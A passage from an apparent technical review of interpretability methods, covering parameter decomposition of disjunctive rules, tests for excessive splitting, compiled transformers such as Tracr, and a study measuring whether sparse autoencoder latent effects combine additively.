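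Suppose a neuron implements a planted "A or B" by reading separate directions for A and B and writing one direction whenever either is present. The penalty favours splitting the weights that read A from those that read B, since each set is needed only for its own condition, but not splitting the weights that write the result, since they do the same thing in both cases. The decomposition would then have two parts leading into one, which accurately describes a disjunction. This is a prediction based on the loss, and nobody appears to have tested it with planted rules.

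The language model has no known ground truth, so the researchers couldn't measure how many merges the penalty prevented. They tested for excessive splitting by varying the number of subcomponents available to the method from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the earlier 10,000), whereas in two kinds of transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence against endless splitting, but a method that merged the same mechanisms every time would also give a stable count.

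The decomposition was also flawed, because some subcomponents it marked as unimportant could still matter a great deal in combination. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps.

Compiled transformers fall between hand-written toy networks and language models. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a short program into transformer weights, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits. With both, an experimenter knows which components carry out each step. The experimenter could write "A or B" as one step in some programs and as two steps in others, but no published test seems to have used either tool to check whether merged rules are labelled correctly.

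### Do the effects of single latents add up?

Sparse autoencoder latents can also interact later in the network, after they have written their directions. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the effects of single latents predict their joint effect on a language model's behaviour. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, then kept or removed random subsets and ran the rest of the model. They fitted predictors to 256 subsets and tested them on another 128.

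Their main measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that the sum of the single effects leaves unexplained. For two latents and all four subsets, it would be one third for both "A and B" and "A or B", and zero for a plain sum. Because the measure squares the interactions, it detects that latents interact but loses the sign that separates "and" from "or". The fitted coefficients for pairs keep the sign.

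The researchers tested six behaviours on each of three models. Single effects predicted the ranking of the subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairwise interactions raised this to 0.996. The correlation improved in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

In all 18, the latents' directions also left less variation unexplained than random rotations of them did. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variation was 0.02 for the latents' directions and 0.12 for the rotations. The autoencoder's choice of directions therefore affects how simply the effects combine.

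Effects were much less additive when the researchers used latents to steer a model. They tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. Single effects gave a rank correlation of only 0.587, and including pairwise interactions raised it to 0.779.

This study planted no rules, and its measure can't show whether a latent is clean. Two clean latents can interact strongly if a later layer computes "A and B" from them. A composite latent can have perfectly additive effects because the experiment keeps or removes it as a whole and never tests its features separately.
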